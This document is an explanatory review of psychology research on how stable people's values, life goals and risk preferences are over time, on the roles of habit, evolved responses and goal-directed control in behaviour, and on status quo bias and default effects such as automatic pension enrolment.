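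Adults' values seem more stable than teenagers'. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, surveyed 270 people three times at four-year intervals, starting when they were in their twenties. Correlations between successive surveys averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* reports correlations of 0.30 to 0.56 over three years among 465 pupils aged 15 to 18. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, studied a national sample of 3,962 people aged 25 to 75 and found their values highly stable over three years. The exception was conservation, a group of values that covers tradition, conformity and security. Among women, its stability peaked at 50 and then declined.

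Vecchione and colleagues also checked whether each person ranked the ten values in a similar order each time, which is closer to what it means for one person's preferences to be stable. For three-quarters of the young adults, the correlation between their own earlier and later rankings was above 0.45 over the first four years and above 0.61 over the next four. So most of them kept recognisably similar priorities, but many reordered some of them.

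Some changes are temporary. Bardi and colleagues describe research in which people valued security more after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but later returned to their previous level. Comparing a survey from just before the attacks with one from several years later would not have revealed this change.

### Life goals from 18 to 40

A value can outlast any particular goal, so steady values do not guarantee steady goals. Some researchers have followed people's life goals directly.

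The longest of these studies of goals began in 1992 with 508 new students at the University of California, Berkeley. They rated the importance of about two dozen life goals, sorted into seven groups, on a scale from 1 to 5. Roberts, O'Donnell and Robins (2004), in *Goal and Personality Trait Development in Emerging Adulthood*, analysed six rounds of ratings from 298 of the students over four years at college. The students largely kept their rank relative to one another in how highly they rated the goals, but the average importance they gave to most goals fell.

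Atherton, Grijalva and colleagues (2020), in *Stability and Change in Personality Traits and Major Life Goals*, added a seventh round when the former students were about 40. By then 251 of them were still taking part. After correcting for measurement error, the researchers found the following correlations:

| Goals | Age 18 to 22 | Age 22 to 40 | Age 18 to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
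| Family and relationships | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Aesthetic, such as being creative | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Political | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Social, such as helping people in need | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Hedonistic, such as having fun | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Economic, such as a successful career | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.49 |

The students' goals changed much faster at college than afterwards. The correlation was still 0.49 at the age of 40, whereas it would have fallen to about 0.08 if it had kept shrinking by the same factor every four years as it did at college. Either the drift slowed or part of what people wanted at 18 was never likely to change.

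All seven kinds of goal became less important on average. The drop was smallest for social goals (0.08 standard deviations) and largest for political goals (0.40). Atherton and colleagues suggest that people drop some goals to concentrate on others, and that by 40 they have achieved some goals and run out of time for others. A married man, for example, may rate getting married as less important because he has already done it, rather than because his values have changed.

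These results probably make goals look steadier than they are, because a woman who gives up writing a novel and takes up pottery can rate "being creative" a 5 both times. The sample is also narrow, since everyone in it had got into Berkeley. About half of the students had dropped out of the study by the last round. Those who stayed had started with slightly weaker political and family goals than those who left, but their other goals were similar.

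### Error that looks like change

Even if nobody's values ever changed, people's scores would differ from one year to the next if their answers depended partly on their mood and on how they happened to read the question. The correlation between one year's scores and the next's would then be below 1.

Comparing short and long gaps between measurements is one way to separate error from change. Error should lower the correlation between two measurements by about the same amount whether they are one year or twenty years apart, whereas real change builds up. Replication Index's *Personality over time* (2021) makes this comparison for a study of engaged couples that the psychologist Kelly began in the 1930s. For every value Kelly measured, the correlation was lower over twenty years than over one, so some people's values had changed relative to other people's.

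The psychologists Anusic and Schimmack turned this reasoning into a formula. The correlation between scores *t* years apart is

r = R × [1 − C × (1 − Sᵗ)]

where R is reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that isn't random error. C is the share of those real differences that can change, and S is the correlation of the changeable part with itself one year later.

Suppose that C is 0.4 and S is 0.8. With a good questionnaire (R = 0.6), the correlation is 0.55 after one year and 0.39 after ten, and it never falls below 0.36. With a poor one (R = 0.25), the corresponding figures are 0.23, 0.16 and 0.15. People change at the same rate in both cases, but anyone who saw only the second set of figures might think people's preferences barely last a year.

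Isolated low correlations are hard to interpret. Stockard, Carpenter and Kahle (2014), in *Continuity and Change in Values in Midlife*, followed adults with an average age of 45 for nine years and found correlations of only 0.13 to 0.23 between their earlier and later values. The correlations alone don't show whether these people's values were unstable, which would contradict the other studies of adults, or whether the measure was unreliable.

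### Attitudes to risk

Economists often treat a person's willingness to take risks as a fixed taste. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, of measures of risk preference, tested this with data on 579,114 people. They applied the formula to 358 measures of three kinds:

- **Attitude questions** ask people how willing they are to take risks, in general or in some area of life. The average reliability was 0.61.
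- **Frequency questions** ask how often people do risky things, such as drinking or gambling. The average was 0.60, but it ranged from 0.18 for questions about ethical behaviour to 0.91 for smoking.
- **Choice tasks** have people choose between gambles or make similar decisions, sometimes for real money. The average was only 0.25.

After separating out measurement error, Bagaïni and colleagues found broadly similar patterns for all three kinds of measure, with some change and a good deal of long-term stability. The low correlations for choice tasks therefore mostly reflect poor measurement rather than rapidly changing tastes. Answers to attitude questions were most stable in middle age.

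Some choice tasks give more consistent results. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing 20 Years of Evidence on the Balloon Analogue Risk Task* covers 220 studies of a game in which people earn more each time they pump up a simulated balloon, but lose the money if it bursts. People's scores on repeated tests had a correlation of 0.54, but showed little or no correlation with their scores on other measures of risk-taking.

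Bagaïni and colleagues found the same lack of agreement across a wider range of measures. The average correlation was 0.17 across all pairs of measures, and around 0.1 or lower between measures of different kinds. Differences in reliability explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how well measures agreed, so measurement error is probably not the main reason. The tasks may partly measure skill with numbers, and how often someone drives dangerously depends on whether he has a car. Pedroni (2017) suggested another explanation, that people may construct their risk preferences when researchers ask about them. Whatever the reason, a man who has consistently described himself as cautious for twenty years may not have consistently chosen the safer gamble.

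If people's willingness to take risks really changes from day to day, the formula will also count those changes as error when surveys are months or years apart. *Time-varying risk and time preferences (2022)* describes a study in which 2,266 people made choices about risk and delay every day during part of 2020. Their risk aversion and patience varied from day to day, partly in line with changes in COVID-19 hospital admissions. Averages for whole survey waves were more stable.

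### Values, life goals or daily choices

Broad values are probably slightly steadier than life goals, and both are much steadier than choices on a given day. The difference between values and goals is uncertain. Over four years, the correlations for values averaged 0.69 and 0.77 among people in their twenties, compared with 0.63 for the Berkeley students' goals. But the students were younger, which should make their goals less steady, and the researchers corrected the students' figures for measurement error, which makes the goals look steadier. For two-year periods, Atherton and colleagues cite correlations of 0.40 to 0.64 for life goals in another study, while Bardi and colleagues give about 0.60 as typical for values.

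Daily choices are less steady partly because each one is a small sample of what a person does. Suppose that someone's choices on one day correlate at 0.25 with her choices on another, and that the fluctuations on different days are unrelated. The average of her choices over ten days would then correlate with the average over another ten days at

10 × 0.25 / (1 + 9 × 0.25) = 0.77

which is as high as any of the averages for values. A question about how willing she is to take risks asks her to do this averaging from memory. In the same way, it may be very hard to predict whether the would-be novelist will write tonight, but fairly easy to predict how many evenings she will spend writing this year.

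### The end-of-history illusion

People may underestimate how much they will change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, argued that people of all ages believe they have changed a lot but will change relatively little in the future. They recruited 7,519 adults aged 18 to 68 through a television show's website and gave them a short personality questionnaire. Some people then answered it again as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to in ten years' time. The researchers compared people's predictions with the memories of people ten years older, so an 18-year-old looking ahead and a 28-year-old looking back were describing the same decade of life. People predicted less change than those ten years older remembered.

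They found the same pattern with Schwartz's ten values in a sample of 2,717 people. Another 7,130 people answered questions about their favourite music, food, hobby and type of holiday, and about who their best friend was. This group also expected fewer changes than older people remembered. For both values and preferences, the gap was smaller among older people but still present among those over 50.

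Soon after the study was published, Jarrett (2013) objected in *"The end of history illusion" illusion* that the researchers had relied on people's memories instead of measuring how much they had changed. A woman who thinks she has matured may remember her younger self as sillier than she was. Quoidbach and colleagues had anticipated this and compared their results with those of 3,808 other adults who had taken a personality test in the mid-1990s and again about ten years later. On a measure of agreement where 1 means no change, the score was 0.52 for the adults tested twice, 0.51 for people's memories and 0.65 for their predictions. People seemed to remember past change accurately but to underestimate future change.

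But this comparison counts measurement error as change. Someone who expects to stay the same can give identical answers for now and for the future, and score a perfect 1. The people in the follow-up answered on two occasions a decade apart, so they would have scored below 1 even if none had changed. Suppose error alone would have brought them down to 0.8, which is within the range of reliabilities that Atherton and colleagues report for their personality scales. Correcting for it gives 0.52 / 0.8 = 0.65, the same as the score for predictions. People would then have predicted about the right amount of change and exaggerated it when looking back. This calculation is rough, because the predictions contain some error too and the two groups took different tests. A better study would record people's predictions and then measure the same people ten years later.

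Faulty memory is less of a problem for the results on preferences, because people can usually remember who their best friend was. But these results can make people seem to underestimate change even when they judge the odds correctly. Someone who thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of having a new best friend in ten years should still answer "the same", because that is more likely. If a hundred people reason like this and are right about the odds, none will predict a change and about forty will experience one. Quoidbach and colleagues partly addressed this by asking another 1,163 people how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person". These people still expected less change than older people reported, but the answers about past change again depended on memory.

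The researchers also asked 170 people about concerts. Some named their current favourite band and said what they would pay now to see it in ten years. Others named their favourite band from ten years ago and said what they would pay to see it in the coming week. The first group offered $129 on average and the second $80. Nobody had to estimate how much they had changed, so exaggerated memories cannot explain the difference. The evidence that people underestimate changes in their tastes is therefore better than the evidence about their personalities, though the size of the error is uncertain in both cases. In the concert study, the payments were hypothetical, and a band that was popular ten years ago may be worse now.

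## How much of what people do is evolved response or habit?

People can want the same thing for twenty years and still spend most of their evenings doing something else, because their goals compete with habits and evolved responses for control of what they do. Experimenters have shown this competition clearly in animals and, in a milder form, in people. It is much harder to say how much of an ordinary day each of the three accounts for, partly because researchers define "habit" differently.

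### Carrying out adaptations

Natural selection favours traits that help an animal and its relatives to leave descendants. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued in 1992 that animals carry out behaviours that helped their ancestors to reproduce, whether or not those behaviours help now. They described organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers", and rejected the idea that animals are trying to leave descendants.

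Tooby and Cosmides used the example of a woman called Susan who salts her eggs. They thought it better to ask what mechanism gives people a taste for salt, and how that mechanism suited people's need for salt and their chances of finding any during the ice ages. They thought it misguided to ask how the salt helps Susan have more children. They accepted that some evolved mechanisms probably do pursue goals, such as staying warm or protecting a baby, but they were sure that none has reproduction itself as its goal.

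It seems reasonable to say that a chess program is trying to win, but by the control standard, people are generally not trying to maximize their fitness. One could object that the program only carries out instructions, so "carrying out adaptations" might likewise describe how an animal works, while "maximizing fitness" describes what it is doing. But a chess program that calculates its moves still plays to win in positions nobody has met before. A man who wanted descendants above all else would be desperate to donate to a sperm bank, which offers several children for very little effort, yet few men show any interest. Many people do want children, but they weigh that goal against their other goals.

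### Animals that drifted from their training

Keller and Marian Breland trained animals for zoos, shops and television commercials by rewarding them with food. By 1961 they had worked with more than 6,000 animals from 38 species, mostly with success. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes some of their failures.

Animal trainers taught a raccoon to pick up a coin and drop it into a metal box, though he was reluctant to let go of it. When he needed two coins to earn his food, he spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them in the box. He did this more and more, even though it earned him nothing. Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, eagerly at first. After some weeks they began to drop the coins on the way, push them along the ground with their snouts and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig would take about ten minutes to move four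 coins six feet, and would not earn enough to eat in a day. About a fifth of the chickens that had to peck a toy capsule off a slide started dragging capsules into the cage and hammering them on the floor.

Each species uses these behaviours to find or prepare food. Raccoons rub and wash crayfish, pigs root in soil, and chickens break open seed pods. Breland and Breland called the change "instinctive drift". They considered whether the pigs had lost interest in the food, but making them hungrier made the problem worse. The Brelands' cases show that evolved responses can take over well-practised behaviour even when the animal ends up much worse off. Because the Brelands picked these cases from their failures, the cases do not show how often this happens.

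Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) thought the pigs' behaviour resembled Pavlovian conditioning more than learning from reward. Pavlov's dogs salivated at a signal that food was coming, even though salivating did not bring the food. The coins also came regularly before food, and after enough repetitions the pigs treated them like something to eat.

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested 40 hungry chicks, one at a time, in a straight runway with a familiar food cup. Whenever the chick moved, the cup moved in the same direction. For half of the chicks, the cup moved half as far as they did, so a chick that started a metre away could reach it by walking two metres. For the others, it moved twice as far. If a chick in this second group walked a metre towards the cup, the gap grew from one metre to two. If it walked a metre away, the cup caught up with it. The chicks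 in the first group did well, but those in the second kept running towards the cup, which moved it further away.

They might have been repeating something they had learned, since the cup was familiar and approaching it had always worked. *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks* (Woodruff and Starr, 1978) makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. The experimenters force-fed chicks from hatching, so the chicks had never walked up to food or pecked at it. When a lit disc regularly came before food, the chicks approached the disc and made feeding movements at it. They also approached when the disc came before water, but not when it came before sand. The chicks were not rewarded for approaching, because the experimenters used an omission procedure, in which responding to the signal cancels the delivery.

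### Three controllers of action

Many psychologists and neuroscientists explain these results by distinguishing three ways in which an animal or person can control an action. A Pavlovian controller learns what a cue predicts:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here V is the predicted worth of whatever follows the cue, r is the worth of what actually followed, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning. Experience changes V, but evolution has largely fixed how the animal responds to it. For example, a chick approaches a cue when V is high and freezes or retreats when V is low.

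A habitual controller learns the worth of an action in a particular situation:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Each time the animal acts, the stored value Q moves part of the way towards the value of the result. The controller doesn't record what the result was, so a Q of 8 could have come from food, water or warmth.

A goal-directed controller predicts the possible outcomes of an action and works out its value when the choice comes up:

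Q = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …

where each p is the probability of an outcome if the animal takes the action, and each u is what that outcome is worth to it now. This takes more time and effort than looking up a stored number, but the answer takes account of whatever the animal has just learned.

Evolved responses, habits and deliberate choices usually favour the same behaviour. A hungry person who smells bread may walk towards the bakery because of the smell, because she turns that way every morning, or because she has decided to buy lunch. Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006) note that virtually all conditioning experiments involve both Pavlovian and reward-based influences, and that either can cause movement from place to place. They simulated a learner in which the two compete, and it acted counterproductively in an omission task and a maze, much as real animals do.

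### The devaluation test

In a devaluation test, experimenters make a reward less valuable and see whether the animal keeps working for it. Suppose a rat presses a lever for food pellets worth 10 to it, the learning rate α is 0.2, and resting is worth 1. The stored value of pressing starts at 0 and rises to 2 after one pellet, 3.6 after two and about 9.9 after twenty. The experimenter then gives the rat the same pellets in a different cage, followed by an injection that makes it sick, so the pellets are now worth −5 to it.

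When the rat returns to the lever, it still has a stored value of 9.9 for pressing, because it hasn't pressed since the food became unpleasant. Under habitual control, it therefore presses. Under goal-directed control, it predicts that pressing will produce a pellet, now worth −5, and rests instead.

If the lever still delivered pellets during the test, the rat would gradually unlearn the habit. The stored value would fall to 6.9 after one bad pellet, then to 4.5, 2.6, 1.1 and −0.1, so the rat would stop pressing after five. Experimenters therefore withhold the food during the test. They compare the rat with others whose food they have not spoiled, because all the rats will press less when no food comes out.

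In 1982 the psychologist Christopher Adams tested whether rats would keep pressing a lever for food pellets after the pellets had made them ill. Rats that had earned 100 pellets in training pressed less, but those that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats that the pellets had not made ill. Extra practice seemed to have turned a goal-directed action into a habit.

Some researchers doubt that habits store values at all. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits Without Values*, proposed that they depend only on repetition:

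H ← H + α(a − H)

where H is the strength of the habit, and a is 1 if the person takes the action and 0 if she does something else. On this account a disappointing result does not weaken a habit directly. If the novel-writer has a miserable evening on her phone, the stored-value formula makes her less likely to pick it up tomorrow, whereas the repetition formula makes her slightly more likely to. Her habit will weaken only when she does something else after dinner, perhaps because she has left the phone in the kitchen.

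### Reward, threat and holding still

Marc Guitart-Masip and colleagues looked for Pavlovian effects in people in *Go and No-Go Learning in Reward and Punishment* (2012). Each time, participants saw one of four abstract pictures, then either pressed a button or did nothing. Pressing usually won money after the first picture and usually prevented a loss after the second, while doing nothing usually won money after the third and usually prevented a loss after the fourth. Participants had to learn by trial and error which response suited each picture.

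People had to learn four equally simple rules: press to win a reward, hold still to win one, press to avoid a loss, and hold still to avoid one. They learned to press for a reward more easily than to hold still for one, but found it easier to learn to avoid a loss by holding still than by pressing. Reward seems to push people towards acting and threat towards holding back, even when this costs them money.

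In the model that Guitart-Masip and colleagues fitted to these choices, doing nothing scores its learned value, while pressing scores

Q(press) + b + πV

where b is a general tendency to press, V is the learned value of the picture, and π is the strength of the Pavlovian push. Suppose a woman has learned that after one of the pictures she wins £1 in 80 per cent of cases by doing nothing and in 20 per cent by pressing. The values are then 0.8 for doing nothing and 0.2 for pressing. If b is 0, π is 1 and the picture has been worth 50p on average, pressing scores 0.7 and she is more likely to hold still. But as she does so she wins more often, V rises towards 0.8, and the score for pressing rises towards 1. The better she gets at winning by doing nothing, the more she is drawn to press.

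These numbers are invented. The effect in people was a bias that many overcame. Some never learned to hold still for a reward, but others learned all four rules, whereas the looking-glass chicks failed to learn their only rule.

### Stored values and planning in people

Nathaniel Daw and colleagues measured how much people rely on stored values and how much on planning in *Model-Based Influences on Humans' Choices and Striatal Prediction Errors* (2011). Seventeen people first picked one of two symbols. Each symbol led to its own second screen 70 per cent of the time and to the other symbol's screen 30 per cent of the time. On the second screen they chose again and either won money or did not. The chances of winning changed slowly, so people had to keep learning.

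Rare transitions distinguish the two controllers. Suppose a man picks the left symbol, which usually leads to a green screen, but this time he lands on a blue screen and wins. A learner that only stores the value of actions will pick left again, because left led to a win. A planner will switch to the right symbol, because it usually leads to the blue screen. People were more likely to repeat a choice that had led to a win, but they also took account of whether the transition had been common or rare.

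Later work suggests that the mixture partly reflects people's confusion about the task. In *Humans Primarily Use Model-Based Inference in the Two-Stage Task*, Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) gave people fuller instructions and a story that explained the transitions, and people's choices then looked almost entirely like planning. The researchers also showed that a planner who misunderstands the task can appear to rely partly on stored values. Even when people do use stored values, that doesn't show that they have a habit, because the values change after each win or loss, while habits are more fixed. The task is better evidence that people can plan than that they usually act without planning.

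### Failures to create habits in the laboratory

If people form habits as Adams's rats did, those who practise an action for long enough should keep doing it when they no longer want the result. Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty reported this in 2009, after having people press buttons for snacks and then eat one of the snacks until they were tired of it. People who had trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, but those who had trained for three days did not.

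In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), Sanne de Wit and colleagues tried to make people less sensitive to a loss of value by training them for longer. They compared short and long training in five experiments, and none showed this effect. These results could mean that adults rarely act out of habit in the strict sense, at least when they are attending to a simple task and know its rewards.

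But a habit can exist without controlling what a person does. In *Time-Dependent Competition Between Goal-Directed and Habitual Response Preparation*, Hardwick and colleagues (2019) had people practise pressing particular keys for particular symbols, then changed some of the pairings. People pressed the new keys correctly when they had plenty of time, but those with more practice often pressed the old keys when forced to respond within a fraction of a second. They had prepared the habitual response first, and replaced it if they had time. De Wit's results may therefore show that people are good at overriding new habits, not that they fail to form them.

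Laboratory habits are only hours or days old, while those outside may go back decades. The same limitation affects research on compulsions, such as repeated checking. *Experience sampling reveals habitual and transdiagnostic properties of compulsivity* describes a study in which researchers asked people about their compulsions during everyday life. Compulsions were much more strongly linked to urges than to anxiety or obsessive thoughts. This would be expected if cues trigger compulsions directly, but people can also feel an urge for something they want very much.

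### How much of an ordinary day is habit?

Wendy Wood, Jeffrey Quinn and Deborah Kashy made the best-known early estimate of how much behaviour is habitual in *Habits in Everyday Life* (2002). Students carried an alarm that went off about once an hour, and wrote down what they were doing, thinking and feeling. The researchers counted a behaviour as a habit if the student did it almost every day and usually in the same place. By this measure, about 43 per cent of what the students did was habitual, and they were thinking about something else more often during habitual behaviour than during other behaviour.

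In *How habitual is everyday life?*, Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025) studied how automatic people's behaviour was rather than how often they repeated it. They sent 105 people in Britain and Australia six text messages a day for a week. Each time, people described what they were doing, rated how automatically they had started it and were carrying it out, and reported whether they had intended to do it. Habit had triggered 65 per cent of the behaviours, and people carried out 88 per cent at least partly by habit. Of all the behaviours, 76 per cent matched people's intentions.

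The 88 per cent figure includes actions that people chose deliberately but carried out automatically, such as deciding to visit a friend and then walking there. The 65 per cent figure is closer to what most people mean by acting out of habit, but it depends on where the researchers divide a rating scale. *Do people rely more on habits when sleepy?* (McLaurin, Gardner and colleagues, 2024) appears to use the same reports. It gives an average rating of 4.34 for starting a behaviour automatically, barely above the middle of a scale from 1 to 7. People therefore rated a typical action as somewhere between automatic and deliberate, whereas the 65 per cent figure classes every action as either habitual or not.

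McLaurin and colleagues also found that people acted slightly more habitually when they were sleepier than usual. Each extra point on a ten-point sleepiness scale went with a rise of 0.14 points in the habit rating. If the novel-writer comes home four points sleepier than usual, her habit rating should rise by only about half a point. Tiredness may well keep her from the desk, but this rise in habitual behaviour is too small to be the main reason.

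The studies measure different things. Wood and her colleagues counted repetition in a stable place, while Rebar and colleagues asked whether an action felt automatic. *The Situated Assessment Method (SAM²)* (Dutriaux, Clark and colleagues, 2023) defines a habit as something a person does regularly whenever it is possible. By this definition, going to church every Christmas Eve is as much a habit as turning off the light on leaving a room. None of these measures is a devaluation test, which checks whether people keep doing something after they no longer want the result. A woman who makes coffee at eight every morning without thinking might stop at once if the coffee tasted of soap. So these studies don't show that two-thirds of what people do would continue after they stopped wanting the result.

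### How often habit and intention agree

According to the University of Surrey's *Our actions are dictated by “autopilot”, not choice, finds new study* (2025), a press release about the text-message study, 46 per cent of behaviours were both triggered by habit and in line with intention. Subtraction gives approximate figures for the rest:

| | Intended | Not intended | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered by habit | 46% | 19% | 65% |
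| Not triggered by habit | 30% | 5% | 35% |
| Total | 76% | 24% | 100% |

Fewer than one action in five was habitual and unintended. Even this figure overstates how often people act against their intentions out of habit, because someone who absent-mindedly fills the kettle may have had no intention either way.

According to the press release, the overlap suggests that people form habits that support their goals. The figures support this only weakly. About 65 per cent of behaviours were habitual and 76 per cent were intended, so if habit and intention were unrelated, one would expect about 49 per cent to be both, which is slightly more than the researchers found. People intended about 71 per cent of their habitual behaviours and about 86 per cent of the others, so most habits match intentions largely because most behaviour does.

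People may also attribute habitual actions to their intentions. In *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, Mazar and Wood (2022) followed 112 American students who drank coffee and ran an online experiment with 809 adults on helping. In both studies, habit predicted what people did at least as well as their moods and other inner states, but people gave more weight to the inner states when explaining their behaviour. For example, a student who has a coffee at ten every day tends to say she had it because she was tired. As in the experiments on choice blindness, a sensible reason for an action isn't good evidence of its cause. Some of the 76 per cent of behaviours that people said they had intended may therefore not have needed an intention.

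### Habits that goals have built

A better argument that habits usually serve goals is based on how habits form. A person has to repeat an action many times in the same setting before it becomes automatic. Rebar (2025), in *Most of your actions are driven by habit, not thought*, points out that people would not put in that effort if the action did nothing for them. She says a daily action typically takes about two months to become a habit, though one study found a range of four to 335 days. Once the habit exists, the person no longer has to decide when to shower or where to stand on the platform. Stigler and Becker's shopper, who goes back to the same shop because searching is expensive, benefits in the same way.

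Dutriaux and colleagues studied 80 behaviours, from eating vegetables to skipping lectures, and found that people were more habitual in those that were more rewarding to them. This fits the idea that habits begin with goals, but it fits equally well with the idea that reward strengthens habits directly, without people aiming for it.

Under either explanation, the goal behind a habit may not outlast the habit's first months. The novel-writer may have started picking up her phone after dinner because a friend had moved abroad and messaged her at that hour. The friend now rarely writes, but she still picks up her phone after dinner. Evidence from rats suggests that the more often she has done this, the less losing the original reason will affect her behaviour.

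How much trouble a strong habit causes depends on whether people's intentions can override it. Psychologists have often assumed that intentions influence behaviour less as a habit gets stronger. *Do habits always override intentions?* (Gardner, Corbridge and McGowan, 2015) tested this with 239 adults. The researchers asked people how automatically they ate unhealthy snacks and how strongly they intended to avoid them, then asked two weeks later what they had eaten.

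Habit and intention mattered to a similar extent. A one-standard-deviation increase in habit went with a 0.23-standard-deviation increase in snacking, and the same increase in intention went with a 0.17 decrease. Intention made about as much difference to people with strong habits as to people with weak ones. Habit, intention and factors such as age and weight together explained only about 11 per cent of the differences in how much people snacked.

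Two weeks of eating covers many separate occasions, and people may follow their intentions in the morning and their habits at midnight. People also reported their own snacking, and those who intended to eat well might have understated it. Still, the study is a fair test of the idea that strong habits make intentions useless, and its results don't support that idea. In their review *What is habit and how can it be used to change real‐world behaviour?*, Gardner, Rebar and colleagues (2024), who have spent years promoting the study of habit, acknowledge the criticism that people overstate its role and treat habit as one influence on behaviour among several.

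If the woman is trying to stop, moving the phone removes the cue, but she will get up and fetch it if she also wants the diversion. The website Silicon Canals reports that the researchers who ran the text-message study expect removing cues to work only for people who already want to change.

### Hunger and the worth of a biscuit

All three formulas need a value for each result, written as r or u. For food, drink, warmth and rest, the state of the body determines much of that value.

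In *Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning* (2014), Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed treating a drive as a measure of how far the body is from where it needs to be, and reward as any reduction in that distance. Suppose a man's hunger is the square of the number of biscuits he is short. If he is four short, his hunger is 16. One biscuit reduces it to 9, so that biscuit is worth 7. When he is one short, the next biscuit is worth only 1. Once he has had enough, another takes him past the target and is worth −1. He values biscuits by the same rule throughout, though someone watching what he would pay for one might think his preferences had changed.

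The three controllers adjust to changes in the body at different speeds. A habit learned during hunger keeps its stored value after a large meal, which is why Tricomi and her colleagues could use fullness as a devaluation test. A Pavlovian response can change almost at once. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational Wanting* (2013), Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats that a metal lever signalled a squirt of unpleasantly strong salt water, and the rats backed away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats crave salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats ran up to it and nibbled it, before they had ever found the salt pleasant.

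Goal-directed action works out values afresh, but it does not always adjust at once when an animal's state changes, because the animal has to know what the outcome is worth in the new state. In 1992 experiments, Bernard Balleine trained rats that were not hungry to press a lever for food, then tested them when they were hungry. Hunger made them press more only if they had previously eaten that food while hungry. The others knew that the lever produced the food, but had not learned how good it tasted in that state.

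The Brelands' pigs fit this account too. Hunger made food more valuable to the pigs, and so also the coins that predicted it. This gave them more reason to carry the coins to the bank, but it strengthened their urge to root at the coins even more.

People can have the same difficulty as Balleine's rats when they plan. The novel-writer decides on a Sunday morning, after a good night's sleep, that she will write on weekday evenings. She knows how to write, and she is right that she would enjoy it while rested. But she has hardly ever tried writing when tired, so she has little idea how much she will value it at nine o'clock on a Tuesday evening.

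## What do people do when they have not chosen anything?

People tend to leave things as they are when they could change them, yet they often dislike having nothing to do. The would-be novelist pays into a pension by default, because her employer enrolled her and she has never filled in the form to leave. On a wet Sunday with a broken phone and no plans, she has no such default, and nothing much happens until she thinks of something to do.

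### Sticking with the status quo

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students questionnaires about imaginary decisions. In one, some students read that they had inherited a sum of money and had four ways to invest it. Others read that the money was already in one of the four investments, and that moving it would cost almost nothing. When the money was not yet invested, 32 per cent of students chose municipal bonds. The share was 47 per cent when the money was already in the bonds, and 21 per cent when it was in something else.

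Some of these groups had only about 20 students, so Samuelson and Zeckhauser pooled the answers to all their questions of this kind. If N is the share of people who pick an option when nothing is in place yet, then roughly

share when the option is the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83 × N

share when another option is the status quo = 0.83 × N

If half of students would choose an option over a single alternative, about 59 per cent choose it when it is the status quo. These equations fit equally well whether about one student in six kept the status quo and the rest chose as they would have anyway, or the status quo swayed every student a little.

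Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions with two groups of just over 300 Americans. They found the bias in decisions about road-safety budgets, investments and jobs, but not consistently in the choice of a car's colour. They suggest this is because most people already know which colours they like, but did not test this explanation.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser also studied real decisions, using records of Harvard employees' health plans. Employees who had joined a plan before 1980 were two to four times as likely to have the old Blue Cross plan as new employees of the same age. Among those aged 52 to 61, for example, half of the long-standing members had it, compared with a quarter of the new employees. Only 3 or 4 per cent of employees switched plans in a typical year.

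Some longer-serving employees had a good reason to stay with Blue Cross, because it let them keep their own doctor. When it introduced a cheaper plan with the same choice of doctors, 466 members switched to it in one year. The gap between longer-serving and new employees therefore probably reflects both bias and sensible loyalty.

### Automatic enrolment in pensions

*The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) describes a large American company that changed its pension plan's default for new employees. Before the change, they had to sign up. Afterwards, the company enrolled them unless they opted out, and put 3 per cent of their pay into a low-risk money market fund.

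According to *The Limits of Defaults* (2021), 86 per cent of new employees took part in the company's retirement savings plan under automatic enrolment, compared with 50 per cent of employees who had to sign up. But the second group had been at the company longer, and when Madrian and Shea compared employees with similar lengths of service, the figures were 86 and 37 per cent. Choi, Laibson and colleagues add that participation across the whole company rose by only 11 percentage points in the first fifteen months, because the company had not automatically enrolled its existing staff.

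Many of the new employees also kept the 3 per cent rate and the money market fund, a combination that few earlier employees had chosen. So automatic enrolment got more people to save, but it probably also led some of them to save less than if they had set their own rate.

### Effort, advice and loss

Researchers usually give three explanations for why people keep a default option: switching takes effort, people take the default as advice, and they judge the alternatives by what they would lose.

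Effort matters in some cases. People in Chile could once opt out of organ donation by ticking a box, but later needed a notarized statement (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019, *When and why defaults influence decisions*). But effort cannot fully explain the questionnaire results, because students had to tick one box whichever option they preferred. They may still have saved themselves some thought by assuming somebody had chosen the existing arrangement for a reason.

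People sometimes seem to treat a default as advice. Madrian and Shea found evidence for this among employees who had joined a company before it introduced automatic enrolment but signed up for the pension afterwards. These employees had to pick a fund themselves, yet they were more likely to pick the default fund than people who had signed up before the change. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had set them.

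The third explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Suppose one job has a better salary and another a shorter commute, and a woman values each advantage at 10 points. If she counts losses double, she gains 10 points and loses 20 by moving from the first job to the second, which leaves her 10 points worse off. The same is true if she moves from the second to the first, so she will stay in whichever job she has.

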